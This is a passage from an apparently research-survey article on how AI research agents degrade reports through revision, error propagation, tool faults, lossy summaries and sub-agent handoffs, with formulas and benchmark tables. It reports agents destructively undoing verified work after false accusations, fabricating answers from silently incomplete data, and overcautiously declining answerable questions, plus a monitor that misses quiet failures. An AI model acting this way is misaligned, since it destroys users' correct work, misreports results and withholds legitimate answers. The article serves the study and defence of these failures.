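Revision probably breaks correct parts because the agent writes a new report each time instead of editing the old one. LangChain's agent is designed to repeat the full cycle of planning, searching and writing for each revision, with the previous report and the feedback as additional input. A correct point stays in the report only if the agent includes it again. Sabharwal and colleagues believe that the commercial agents work in much the same way, although their makers disclose little about them.

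To test the explanation, they measured how much of the second version survived in the third. GPT-4.1 kept 27% of the web addresses it had cited and 1.8% of the five-word sequences, and its break rate was 23.6%. GPT-4.1-mini kept 37% and 6.6%, with a break rate of 18.6%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash kept 54% and 26.7%, with a break rate of 9.0%. The models that kept more had lower break rates, as the explanation predicts, but there are only three models, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash also wrote the best first reports and used far more computation.

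In *ScaffoldAgent*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared ways of handling 100 follow-up requests. An agent that restarted the research scored 56.8 out of 100, and one that rewrote the whole first report scored 59.7. Their own system, which updates only the affected sections, scored 72.6. It also wrote better first reports than the competing agent, so part of its lead doesn't come from local editing, and they call the test preliminary.

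The best-controlled comparison found a much smaller effect. In *MemMend* (Shi and Li, 2026), GPT-5.6-Sol corrected answers to questions about long conversations, either by replacing a few words or by rewriting the answer. Both methods used the same evidence and the same rule for choosing which answers to revise. Replacing words scored 0.4 to 1.0 points higher, out of 100, on a measure of word overlap with the correct answer. These answers were short, so a rewrite had little correct content to damage. The result shows that rewriting is not very harmful in itself, but it is weak evidence about reports of several thousand words.

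The damage seems to depend on whether the model copies the passages that need no change or rewrites them, rather than on the length of the output. The reviser that Chen and colleagues tested also had to write out a complete report, yet it broke only about a tenth of the covered points after content feedback. Chen and colleagues say the causes are not yet fully understood.

Models also tend to rewrite even when the harness doesn't require it. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, planted small bugs in 400 short programs. One bug could be fixed by changing a single line, but GPT-5.4 added 60 lines. Telling models to keep as much of the original code as possible reduced the average amount of unnecessary change by about a third, and slightly more of the repaired programs passed their tests. The same instruction would be an easy precaution for reports, though it would leave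 much of the problem in place.

Sometimes a complete rewrite is the right choice. *Detect, Remask, Repair* (2026) compared local repair with full rewriting for summaries of developing events. Local repair worked for changed numbers and other specific facts, but full rewriting gave better summaries when later news changed the overall picture. If the engineers withdrew their estimate for the footbridge, correcting one sentence would leave in the report a recommendation that depended on the withdrawn estimate.

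### When the feedback is wrong

The feedback in all these experiments was reasonable, but *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studied what agents do when someone falsely blames them for a problem. Its September 2026 benchmark, CAVE-Bench, has 365 tasks. Most involve software, configuration or online services, but some concern documents. In one, an agent removes duplicates of a quarterly report and keeps the registered master copy. A colleague then claims that a newer version exists and that the agent kept an outdated file.

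Each run starts from work that the researchers have verified as correct. The agent is then told that the work is wrong, but not how to fix it. The files contain some evidence that the work is correct, such as the registration of the master copy, but the agent can't access the fact that would refute the accusation. The right response is to leave the work alone and ask for the missing evidence. Afterwards, software runs a fixed series of events that depend on the work, and a run counts as damaged if any of them fails.

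The researchers tested 14 models in Claude Code. The table shows eight of them.

| Model | Released in 2026 | Runs with damage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | June | 12.5% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | August | 17.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 19.7% |
| Kimi K3 | July | 23.4% |
| Grok 4.5 | July | 27.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | July | 48.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | February | 60.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | March | 60.1% |

These models are four to ten months old, much newer than those in the two studies of report revision. Weaker models typically accepted that the existing work was at fault and acted on that. The strongest ones more often cited the evidence for the existing work but damaged it anyway. In one task, a manager blamed a website's approved security certificate for a fault. GPT-5.6-Sol recognised that it had no replacement certificate and that removing the existing one would cut off secure connections to the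 site, but still removed it.

In Mao and colleagues' results, agents used evidence to defend work they had just finished 7 percentage points less often than earlier work that came with saved evidence. But average damage to the fresh work was about one point lower. Most of the stronger models did more damage to fresh work, and the four weakest did less. The results therefore only partly support the paper's conclusion that agents protect fresh work less well.

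The harness made a large difference for some models. Grok 4.5 damaged 27% of runs in Claude Code and 43% in OpenCode, while GPT-5.6-Sol stayed between 48 and 50% in all four harnesses tested.

The researchers also tried a rule that forbids undoing verified work without new evidence that the agent can check in its files. For GPT-5.6-Sol and MiniMax-M3 together, the rule reduced the share of damaged runs from 41.9% to 13.2%. The share fell to 11.9% when the harness blocked destructive actions until the agent cited such evidence or a user confirmed a second time. Every accusation in the benchmark is false, so an agent that ignored them all would never damage anything. The study did not test how often these safeguards would stop an agent from correcting a real mistake.

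## How an early mistake reaches the final analysis

The first draft of a report may already depend on a much earlier mistake. In the footbridge example, suppose the agent plans to find out what replacement and repair would cost, but not what each figure covers. The searches then return pages about costs, most of which repeat the 4.2 million figure. The sub-agent notes it, and the lead agent puts it beside the repair estimate and concludes from the two numbers that replacement is cheaper. Every later step follows the plan, so someone who checked the steps one at a time would find little wrong.

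### From a guess to a premise

In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined 2,790 research runs by agents that used GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4.5. They divided each run into stretches of work with a single aim, and experts marked the stretches that contained a harmful error. Wrong guesses that the agent later dropped did not count. For example, searching for a person's name to see whether it fits the question is an error only if the agent goes on to treat the name as established without evidence.

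About 68% of the runs contained at least one harmful error, as did 36.9% of the runs that ended with the right answer. Agents made errors at a much higher rate when they made decisions or wrote the final answer than when they searched. Gaps in the evidence were the most frequent fault, but runs with certain rarer faults, such as a skipped check or an early fixation on one candidate, were more likely to fail, probably because a gap may affect only a detail, while a wrong candidate affects everything the agent does next.

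Zhan, Fan and colleagues studied errors that spread in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (January 2026, since revised). They tested the deep research agents of Gemini, OpenAI, Perplexity, Qwen, Grok and Salesforce on a set of 100 questions called DeepHalluBench. Software split each run into individual claims and planned actions, then compared the claims with the pages the agent had retrieved. The study sorts errors into four categories.

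| Category | What goes wrong | Range across agents |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | A claim has no support in the retrieved pages, or cites a page that does not support it | 10–15% of claims unsupported, 7–21% wrongly attributed |
| Noise-induced | The agent retrieves relevant evidence but makes little use of it | Score of 0.10–0.48, where 1 is worst |
| Intent | The plan ignores a condition in the question or departs from the question | 4–28% of conditions ignored, 0.4–3.9% of planned actions off course |
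| Propagation | A planned action builds on an earlier false claim | 0.2–1.8% of planned actions |

The last two rows leave out Grok, which does not show its plans. The rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because Zhan and colleagues chose 75 questions that had caused errors in two other agents and altered the other 25 to make them unanswerable.

Propagation is rare compared with the other categories, but each run contains many actions, with an average of about 155 in the 20 runs that two annotators checked by hand. At that length, a rate of 0.2 to 1.8% would mean between one affected action every three runs and almost three per run. A single misdirected search early on can determine what the agent reads afterwards. The rate also counts only actions, so it excludes false claims that go straight from the agent's notes into the report.

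Zhan and colleagues linked two errors when the later one followed logically from the earlier one, or when an action relied on a false claim. They could do this for three agents. For Gemini and OpenAI, more than 57% of the errors that began a chain occurred in the first third of the run. This is weaker evidence than it seems that early errors are especially dangerous, because more steps follow an early error, which gives the software more chances to link it to a later one. One claim can also follow from another without being caused by it, for instance if the agent took both from the same misread page. In *EDGE*, Hou, Pitre and colleagues (2026) test for causation more directly. They repair the earlier error, continue the run with the same tool results and check whether the later error disappears.

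Zhan and colleagues also describe an *anchor effect*, in which agents rely disproportionately on what they retrieve first. The number of passages agents used dropped steeply in the later stages of a run. Agents may need less new material once they have answered most of a question, but this does not fully explain the drop, because the penalty for neglecting relevant evidence tended to rise late in the run, even when the retrieved pages were more relevant than before. A stronger model did not help in a small test with 20 questions. The measure of early use in Salesforce's agent was 38.9% with GPT-4o and 39.4% with GPT-5.

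The researchers use the term *homogeneity bias* for a preference for information that many passages repeat. They grouped retrieved passages by meaning and looked at the most relevant quarter of the groups. Agents ignored 84% of the small groups and 74% of the large ones. However, a group counted as used if the agent drew on any passage in it, which favours large groups. If an agent had a 10% chance of using each passage, it would ignore 90% of single passages but only 73% of groups of three (0.9³), even with no preference for repetition. The researchers controlled for relevance but not for this effect of group size.

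Under either explanation, a fact that appears only once is more likely to be lost than one that is repeated. In the footbridge case, the cost of 4.2 million might appear in the study, the council minutes and three news articles, while the words "excluding maintenance" appear on a single page.

### Half a table without an error message

An agent can also start from bad data because a tool fails. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) built 30 tasks that required agents to read files, query databases or request data from a server, and deliberately introduced nine kinds of fault. Some faults, such as denied access or a locked database, produced an error message. Others made the tool return damaged or incomplete data without an error message. Each task had another route to the answer. Four agents, using Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku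 4.5, made 2,100 runs with faults.

In one run, a tool returned only half the rows of a table, with no sign that any were missing. The agent added up the rows it received and reported "total revenue across all rows: 32000.00", but the true total was $48,750. The sum was correct for those rows, so repeating the addition would not have revealed that the total was incomplete.

The researchers counted any specific answer that was wrong or unsupported as fabricated. This definition is broader than the usual one, which covers only content with no basis in the source, since the 32,000 did come from real rows. Agents fabricated an answer in 17.3% of the runs, answered correctly in 45.6%, and gave no result or reported that the data was unavailable in the other 37.1%. The fabrication rate was 5.5% for DeepSeek-V4 and between 19 and 26% for the other models. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave almost as many correct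 answers as DeepSeek-V4 but fabricated more than three times as often.

The kind of fault affected the agents' behavior more than the choice of model did. With incomplete data, agents fabricated in 38.3% of runs. When the operating system refused access to a file, they fabricated in 15.3% of runs and reported failure in 78.1%. The 38.3% figure probably understates the effect, because in about 100 of those 324 runs the fault never occurred or had nothing to damage, such as when the tool returned a single row.

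Different faults affect different tasks, so Kaynar and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison. They interrupted the same tool at the same point and varied only what it returned.

| What the tool returned | Correct | Fabricated | No result reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete data | 42.0% | 35.2% | 22.8% |
| A valid but empty result | 55.6% | 19.8% | 24.7% |
| A message that the data was unavailable | 60.5% | 16.0% | 23.5% |

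Agents gave up about equally often in all three conditions, so the message led many of them to look for the data elsewhere and find it, as well as making them honest about failure. Agents given half a table had no reason to look, because it has the same form as a whole one. Kaynar and colleagues call this "silent ingestion". When a tool returned incomplete or malformed data, agents repeated the request at most once in 91% of cases. Repeating it would not have helped much, since the tool would have returned the same damaged data. Counting the rows in some other way would have been a more useful check.

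Without step-by-step reasoning, the rate of fabrication from incomplete data rose from 38 to 52%. Telling agents to report unavailable data and never invent a value reduced fabrication when access was refused, from 15 to 6%, but not when data was incomplete, where the rate was 40% compared with 38% before. Agents can follow that instruction only if they recognise that something is missing.

Making agents more cautious in general can also keep them from answering questions that have answers. Of the 25 DeepHalluBench questions without an answer, Salesforce's agent correctly reported that 20 had none, and Qwen's did so for 18. But neither agent answered any of the 25 difficult questions that did have an answer. Gemini's agent did not recognise any of the unanswerable questions.

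### What a monitor recovered

Kaynar and colleagues then added a monitor that used a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. After a visible error, the monitor followed the agent's work and could send corrections, such as telling it to stop repeating a request that would never succeed. Before the agent submitted its answer, ordinary software checked whether the main values appeared in any tool output and recalculated sums, averages and counts from the retrieved rows. The stronger model then assessed whether the answer addressed the original question. If a check failed, the agent could revise its answer once.

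An early version asked a model whether the answer was fabricated. It rejected 118 answers, 46 of them wrong and 39 correct. The model had no way to check the true answer, so its judgments were mostly guesses.

With the final version, correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3% and fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. In 2,100 runs, that is about 225 more correct answers and 136 fewer fabrications. The two Llama agents improved the most. Claude Haiku 4.5 fabricated less often, but its rate of correct answers fell by 5.7 percentage points. Some of the improvement may come from the stronger model's advice, which the system requested an average of 6.4 times per run.

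The monitor reduced fabrication least when data was incomplete, the condition in which agents fabricated most. The rate fell only from 38.3 to 32.1%. In 224 of the 324 runs with incomplete data, the monitor never acted, because no error message had appeared. Its calculations could not reveal the error either, because the retrieved rows did add up to 32,000. To find that error, the monitor would have needed information from outside the tool's output, such as the number of rows in the original file. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, a 2026 study of tool faults, includes a case that even a row count would miss, in which the tool returns a number of the expected kind that is wrong by 20 to 60%.

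### Accurate summaries and changed decisions

In a chain of agents, the incomplete data may be another model's summary. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested how such summaries affect investment judgments. The study used 300 management discussions from the quarterly filings of large US companies and 297 transcripts of earnings calls, in which managers present results to investors. GPT-5.4-mini reduced each text to 20 bullet points, about 4% of its original length.

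A second model, either Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite or Claude Haiku 4.5, then read the full text or the summary. It estimated the probability that the text pointed to each of three outcomes for the share price over the next quarter: a fall of more than 5% (bearish), a rise of more than 5% (bullish), or something in between (neutral). These correspond loosely to sell, buy and hold. The researchers averaged three readings and took the most probable outcome as the decision. The table shows how often the decision differed from the one based on the full text.

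| What the second model read | Filings | Earnings calls |
|---|---|---|
| The full text again | 7.0% | 5.7% |
| A plain summary | 31.5% | 24.9% |
| A summary written to keep context | 21.2% | 22.1% |
| The better of two such summaries, chosen by an agent that checked the source | 19.5% | 19.9% |

A plain summary therefore changed the decision more than four times as often as a second reading did. *Flippin' heck* (Klement, 2026), a column for investors, gives higher rates for a second reading, 11% for filings and 9% for calls, but only for the Gemini model. The two sources are compatible for filings, because the paper's 7.0% is an average of two models with a standard deviation of 5.6 points, which implies about 11% for one and 3% for the other. Gemini's rate with plain summaries, 33.0%, is still three times the 11% for a second reading. These figures include changes between neutral and bullish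 or bearish, so they do not mean that a third of the decisions switched between buying and selling.

The summaries could have this effect without containing false statements. Lee and colleagues divided the filings into single facts and labelled each one as a headline (such as a rise in sales), context that affects how to read a headline, or routine text. Context made up 25% of the facts in the filings but only 9% of those in the summaries. When they added the omitted context to summaries that had changed a decision, this restored the original decision in 37% of cases. Adding the same number of random or routine facts restored it in 16 to 19%. This is good evidence that missing context caused some of the changed decisions, but most remain unexplained. The difference was smaller for earnings calls, at 33% against 19 to 27%.

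On a call by the defence company Lockheed Martin, for example, managers described Golden Dome as an opportunity whose value they could not yet quantify. One summary called Golden Dome and munitions "the main new upside", and the second model's decision was bullish. Another summary kept the managers' reservation, and the decision was neutral, the same as with the full text.

A decision based on a summary can differ from one based on the full text without being worse, because the full-text decision may itself be wrong. Lee and colleagues give one indication that the changes did harm, from a test of the summaries in a commercial system that forecasts share returns. Their figures imply that the correlation between forecast and actual returns was about an eighth lower with plain summaries than with the full documents. With their own method, it was 8.3% higher than with the full documents. They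 give no margin of error for these results, and the main experiment used small, inexpensive models.

### What a sub-agent's report leaves out

The second model in the investment experiment could not tell from 20 fluent bullet points which reservations were missing. A lead agent has the same problem when it reads a sub-agent's report. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) reports that an earlier analysis, *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025), attributed a large share of failures to information that was lost or misread as it passed between agents. Newer studies examine more closely what is lost.

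A sub-agent's report can omit how uncertain the sub-agent was. Suppose it found two estimates for repairing the footbridge, 4.9 million and 3.9 million, and chose the first because the document was slightly newer. Its report states "Repair would cost 4.9 million", just as it would if every source had agreed. At 3.9 million, repair would have been cheaper than replacement. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, argue that this loss is built into the way agents exchange work. A tool request or a filled-in field records what an agent decided but not how close the alternatives were. In their small experiments, receiving agents were less overconfident when they also got a signal of the uncertainty. The work is mainly a position paper. It proposes passing on part of the model's internal state, which is harder to arrange than adding a sentence about the second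 estimate to the report.

Reports can also leave out limits on how the next agent may use a fact. *Facts Without Rules* (2026) describes summaries that keep the fact but drop phrases such as "for the scheduler only". Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, found that requirements an agent had correctly identified as conditions for going ahead often reappeared as caveats after a summary or a new plan. The next agent could then mention the caveat and ignore it. When the researchers passed the requirement on directly as a condition, it always survived.

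Details also get lost when the lead agent writes instructions for a sub-agent. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) had agents build software for scientific and business tasks. In 29 of 292 builds (9.9%), the lead agent had a necessary detail, such as the name of a data field, but left it out of every request to the sub-agent that wrote the code. Among builds that checked compliance with rules, those with such a loss scored 0.18 on average, and the others scored 0.44. Harder builds may have had both more losses and lower scores, so the lost details may not explain the whole difference.

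How much a report can be trusted depends partly on how many sources the sub-agent had to combine. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) compared sampled sentences from three open-source research systems with the material each agent had received. In MS-Agent, 0.9% of sentences in summaries of single web pages had a mistake in content or citation. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the rate was 62% for summaries of all of a search's results and 71% for the notes that sub-agents wrote from them. The size of the difference is uncertain because AI-Q's sub-agents used a small model and the software that judged the sentences agreed exactly with human annotators in only 76% of cases.

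Some of these mistakes reached the final reports unchanged. In one pattern, the agent that read the search results invented a claim, and the next two agents repeated it. Checking either of those two against its own input would have found no error, because the input already contained the claim. But Hirsch and colleagues traced only about 15% of the mistakes in AI-Q's final reports to earlier agents. The lead agent introduced the rest, often by leaving out or mixing up citations.

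When AI-Q's lead agent received short verbatim excerpts from the sources instead of the sub-agents' notes, the share of claims adequately supported by their citations rose from 64.5% to 69.7%, and report quality stayed the same. The test used 50 questions, so a gain of this size could be due to chance, but the change is simple and did no apparent harm.

Liu used 56 small text games with hidden rules to measure how much is lost when work passes from one agent to another. In one condition, a single agent played a game eight times and kept its full history. In the other, eight agents played once each, and each left the next a note of at most 300 characters, which was enough space to state all the rules. The chain of agents lost between 19% and 48% of the benefit of experience, depending on the model.

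Most of the loss came from writing each note from the previous note. Changing agents did not cause it, since each new agent did as well as the single agent when it received the complete record of earlier games. When the writer could consult the full record, notes of the same length recovered 70 to 82% of the loss in the games where it was largest. Telling writers to include evidence, or to list what was confirmed and what was still open, made little difference. Liu's explanation is that some rules become visible only when an agent compares several games, which a writer who has seen one game and a short note cannot do.

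Research for a report about bridges can depend on the same kind of comparison as games with invented rules, although the tasks are very different. If one sub-agent knows what the replacement cost covers and another knows what the repair cost covers, neither has a reason to think its detail is worth reporting.

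## The arithmetic of errors over many steps

In the footbridge example, the cost estimate went through five rewritings between the engineers' study and the revised briefing. A long job can involve many more, and then even a reliable step loses a lot. If a fact survives each step with probability p, it survives n steps with probability

S(n) = pⁿ

With p = 0.98 and 20 steps, this gives 0.67, so the final text keeps about two thirds of the facts on average.

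The formula assumes that every fact has the same chance of surviving a step, that this chance stays the same regardless of what happened in earlier steps, and that a lost fact never comes back. It holds whether or not facts are lost independently, but independence affects how the losses are spread across reports. If ten essential facts are lost independently, only 1.8% of reports will still have all ten after 20 steps. If facts tend to disappear together, as when software cuts off the end of a summary, many more reports will be complete, but the incomplete ones will be missing many more facts.

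Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, apply the same model to whole tasks in which a single error means failure. The number of steps a model can complete with probability s is then

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that gets 98% of steps right has an even chance of completing 34 steps without an error. At 99% the number of steps rises to 69, and at 99.9% it rises to 693. A small gain in reliability on each step can therefore make much longer jobs possible.

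### Why measured losses slow down

In the DELEGATE-52 benchmark, models edit a document and then reverse the edit. The benchmark reports a score after every round trip, so its data can test the formula. The predictions in the table are new calculations from the scores in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*. These calculations assume that the score is the share of content that survives, which is only roughly true.

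| Model | Score after one round trip | Predicted after ten | Measured after ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 72.2 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 55.0 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 55.6 | 71.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 39.4 | 64.1 |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 41.1 | 48.3 |

All 19 models in the study did better than the formula predicts. GPT-5.4 lost 5.7% of its score in the first round trip, 3.2% in the fifth and 0.8% in the tenth.

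Part of the reason is probably that some documents are more fragile than others. Suppose half the documents never degrade and the other half lose 10% of their content on every round trip. The average loss on the first trip is 5%. Losing 5% on every trip would leave 60% of the content after ten trips (0.95¹⁰), but the actual average is 67%, or (1 + 0.9¹⁰) / 2. By the tenth trip the overall loss falls to 2.8%, because the fragile documents still lose 10% each time but make up less of the remaining content. In general, if each document keeps a fraction p of its content per trip, the average of pⁿ across documents after n trips is never lower than the average p raised to the power n.

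A mixture in which two thirds of the documents lost nothing and one third lost 17% per round trip would have an average within about 1.2 points of all ten of GPT-5.4's published scores. But that average could never fall below about 67, and in the longer relays GPT-5.4 was down to 58.7 after 50 round trips, so the other two thirds must have been losing something too. Other mixtures would fit the first ten scores equally well.

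Large single losses follow the same pattern. GPT-5.4 lost at least ten points on the first round trip in 13.9% of runs. If that rate had held, 78% of runs would have had such a loss by the tenth round trip, but only 55.2% did.

Some facts in a document can also be easier to lose than others. When GPT-5.4 repeated a single pair of edits, it lost 6 points on the first round trip and only about 7 more over the next nine. The main relays also repeated some edits, so their scores cannot show how much of the slowdown comes from fragile documents and how much from repetition.

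### The same puzzle in longer tasks

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes with a given probability, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute the task would take a person. Its success rate would then fall exponentially with task length, so doubling the length would square the probability of success. Ord took the fit with METR's data as indirect evidence that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

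Under a constant rate, a model's 80% horizon should be about a third of its 50% horizon. METR's original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found it to be only a quarter to a sixth, so models failed on shorter tasks more often than the constant rate implies. In February 2026 Ord gave up the hypothesis. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted a later analysis that used

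S(t) = exp(−(t/s)ᵏ)

where t is the length of the task and s sets the scale. The failure rate is constant if k = 1 and falls during the task if k is below 1. The estimates were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people.

But Ord noted in 2025 that a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same curve even if the failure rate within each task is constant. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that the curve alone is not enough to distinguish the two explanations, and proposes running each task more than once. Suppose an agent succeeds on half of all four-hour tasks. If it has an independent 50% chance of success on every run, two runs of the same task will both succeed 25% of the time. If it always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest, both runs will succeed 50% of the time.

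Zhao found no model in METR's data for which repeated runs clearly indicated a falling failure rate. In an older release of the data, the runs indicated a rising rate for five leading models, while in a newer release the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. The method relies on assumptions that cannot be tested with the data, and an apparent rise could also mean that human time is a poor measure of how hard a task is for an agent. Still, the analysis removes the main reason for believing that agents become more reliable as they go on. The same approach would work for documents. Running an editing job several times on each file would show whether the same files were damaged each time.

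### Errors that lead to more errors

The constant-rate model can also overestimate success over many steps. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of five-letter words, each with a number. In every turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

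The researchers scored each addition separately, so carrying forward a wrong total did not count as a new error. Accuracy still declined over the turns. To find out why, they replaced the model's earlier answers with a history that contained a chosen share of errors. The more errors it contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. They call this *self-conditioning*. They reason that a model learns to continue a text in a likely way, and after many mistakes, another mistake is a likely continuation.

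Larger models handled a long history better, but not one full of errors. Qwen3 models in thinking mode, which write out their reasoning before they answer, showed no self-conditioning even when every earlier answer was wrong. Removing earlier turns from the context also reduced the effect. Asking the model to check its answers did not fully solve the problem.

Adding numbers is far simpler than writing a report, but Sinha and colleagues also observed the effect in more realistic agent tests. The effect may matter less now that thinking models are common. But thinking does not help with an error inherited from an earlier step if nothing in the current files reveals it.

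### Adding repair

So far nothing that was lost has come back. Suppose instead that each step damages a share e of the facts that are correct and restores a share r of those that are wrong or missing. If c is the share that is correct, then

cₜ₊₁ = (1 − e)cₜ + r(1 − cₜ)

The share stops changing when losses equal gains, that is, when ec = r(1 − c). It therefore settles at

c* = r / (e + r)

With an error rate of e = 0.02 and no repair, everything is eventually lost. With a repair rate of r = 0.08, the share of correct details is 82% after 20 steps, compared with 67% without repair, and it eventually settles at 80%. This final level depends only on the ratio of the two rates, so halving the error rate raises it as much as doubling the repair rate.

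Sabharwal and colleagues measured both rates in their revision experiments, which they called the break rate and the incorporation rate. The settling levels below are new calculations from those rates, not results of the study. The pass rate is the share of grading criteria that a report met.

| Model | Settling level, rates from first guidance | Settling level, rates from second guidance | Pass rate before second guidance | Pass rate after |
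|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 70.5% | 59.6% | 59.9% | 60.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 68.6% | 53.5% | 62.2% | 58.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 74.7% | 77.9% | 71.1% | 74.6% |

At the second-guidance rates, GPT-4.1's reports started above the level they would settle at and got worse, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash's started below theirs and improved. This agreement does not test the model, because the rates and the final pass rates come from the same revision. The comparison is also slightly uneven because the rates seem to pool all criteria, while the pass rates average the 50 tasks, which makes the pass rates two to three points higher.

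A fairer test is to predict the second revision from the rates in the first. This prediction fails for GPT-4.1, whose pass rate fell when the earlier rates implied a rise towards 68.6%. The incorporation rate dropped for all three models, perhaps because the first revision had dealt with the easiest gaps. The settling level is therefore where the pass rate would end up if the underlying rates stayed constant, but they changed considerably within one or two revisions.

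The formula also helps explain why self-reflection achieved so little. At the rates measured for self-reflection, GPT-4.1's pass rate would settle at 51.4% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's at 62.1%. Their first reports had pass rates of 51.6% and 63.9%, so further reflection would barely change the pass rates. An agent that wrote a new report of the same quality each time would show the same balance of gains and losses.

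To repair a fact, an agent has to notice the error and then find the correct version. If it notices 30% of errors and can correct 90% of those, r is 0.27. Guidance in the revision experiments helped mainly with noticing, and the agents could search the web for the correct version. In DELEGATE-52 a model had only the current files. It might have caught a wrong amount that no longer matched a total elsewhere in the ledger, but it could not tell from an otherwise consistent file that the 321.50 for the train ticket was once 312.50. For errors of that kind, r is practically zero without the original, however capable the model, and the share of correct facts can only fall.

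### What 27-hour tasks say about repair

Agents nevertheless complete very long jobs. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, November 2026) reports that public models succeed half the time on tasks that take skilled humans up to 27 hours. At a constant failure rate, that is a 2.5% chance of failing per hour of human work.

Suppose such a task takes 1,000 steps and any uncorrected error ruins it. To have an even chance of success, an agent could leave errors uncorrected in only 0.07% of steps. If it made mistakes in 2% of its steps, it would have to repair more than 96% of them. The number of steps is invented, and we cannot tell from a time horizon whether a model makes few errors or corrects many. But an agent that made errors at anything like the rates in the editing tests and never corrected them could not finish work of this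 length. Some direct evidence of repair comes from METR's researchers, who read failed runs for the original study and found that newer models adapted to mistakes markedly better than an early GPT-4, which tended to repeat actions that had not worked.

The 27-hour figure is uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculates that a systematic error in the human times, as large as the normal variation between people, would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The 27 hours could then be anywhere from 12 to 62. The trend over time was much more stable in the same analysis.

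For document work, the kind of task matters more than the exact number of hours. The long tasks are mostly software tasks whose answers a program can check, and an agent can often run its code and see that it fails. Results are weaker where success is a matter of judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents do substantially worse when evaluators score the work as a whole instead of by algorithm.

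A program can also pass all its tests after the agent has forgotten much of what it read, so an agent can have a high success rate on long tasks and still lose a lot of detail. A written report has no such tests, so the agent seldom gets a signal that something needs fixing.

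## Tracing claims back to their sources

Source tracing is the closest thing to a test for a written report. A person or program looks up the passage that should support each claim.

### From a sentence to a verdict

The first step is to split the text into single claims, because one sentence often contains several. Suppose the footbridge briefing reads: "Replacement would cost 4.2 million and close the bridge for eight months, which is a price worth paying." Claimify, a method from *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025), uses a language model to keep the parts of a sentence that evidence could confirm or refute and drop the rest. Here it would drop the opinion about the price and leave two claims, one about the cost and one about the closure.

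Next, the checker has to find the cited passage. Software can read the links in a report, but it has to guess how much text each citation covers. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) apply a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. If a three-sentence paragraph ends with a reference to the budget paper, their software tests all three sentences against that paper, even if the writer meant it to support only the last.

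A judge, usually another language model, then compares the claim with the source. Chen and colleagues, who measured how revision damages reports, use three verdicts: the source supports the claim, contradicts it, or does not settle it. Under the judging instructions in *CompareDR* (2026), a source that supports half a claim gives only partial support, and a page that fails to download does not count as a contradiction. The instructions also separate whether the cited source supports a claim from whether the claim is true, so a wrong citation still counts as wrong even if a second source confirms the claim.

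The last step is to record the claim, the passage and the verdict together, so the next reader does not have to repeat the search. According to the survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), existing systems often record their sources or tool calls but do little to link them to individual claims.

### Faithfulness and groundedness

Chen and colleagues summarise the verdicts in two measures. If E is the set of all claims in a report, E_cited the claims with at least one citation, and S the claims that their cited sources support, then

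citation faithfulness = |S| / |E_cited|

claim groundedness = |S| / |E|

Suppose a briefing makes ten claims and cites sources for five, and the sources support four of those five. Citation faithfulness is 4/5 = 80%, and claim groundedness is 4/10 = 40%. The five uncited claims may all be true, but the reader has nothing to check them against. If the agent deleted the one bad citation and kept the claim, groundedness would stay at 40% but faithfulness would rise to 100%, so an agent can raise its faithfulness by citing less.

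The gap between faithfulness and groundedness is large in real reports. On one set of questions, sources supported 63.6% of the cited claims in first drafts by OpenAI's deep research agent (faithfulness), but only 28.8% of all the claims (groundedness). Dividing the second figure by the first shows that about 45% of the claims had a citation. Perplexity's Sonar scored 71.7% for faithfulness and 56.4% for groundedness, so about 79% of its claims had a citation. The two agents had similar faithfulness scores, but Sonar's sources supported almost twice as large a share of all its claims.

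### Links to pages that never existed

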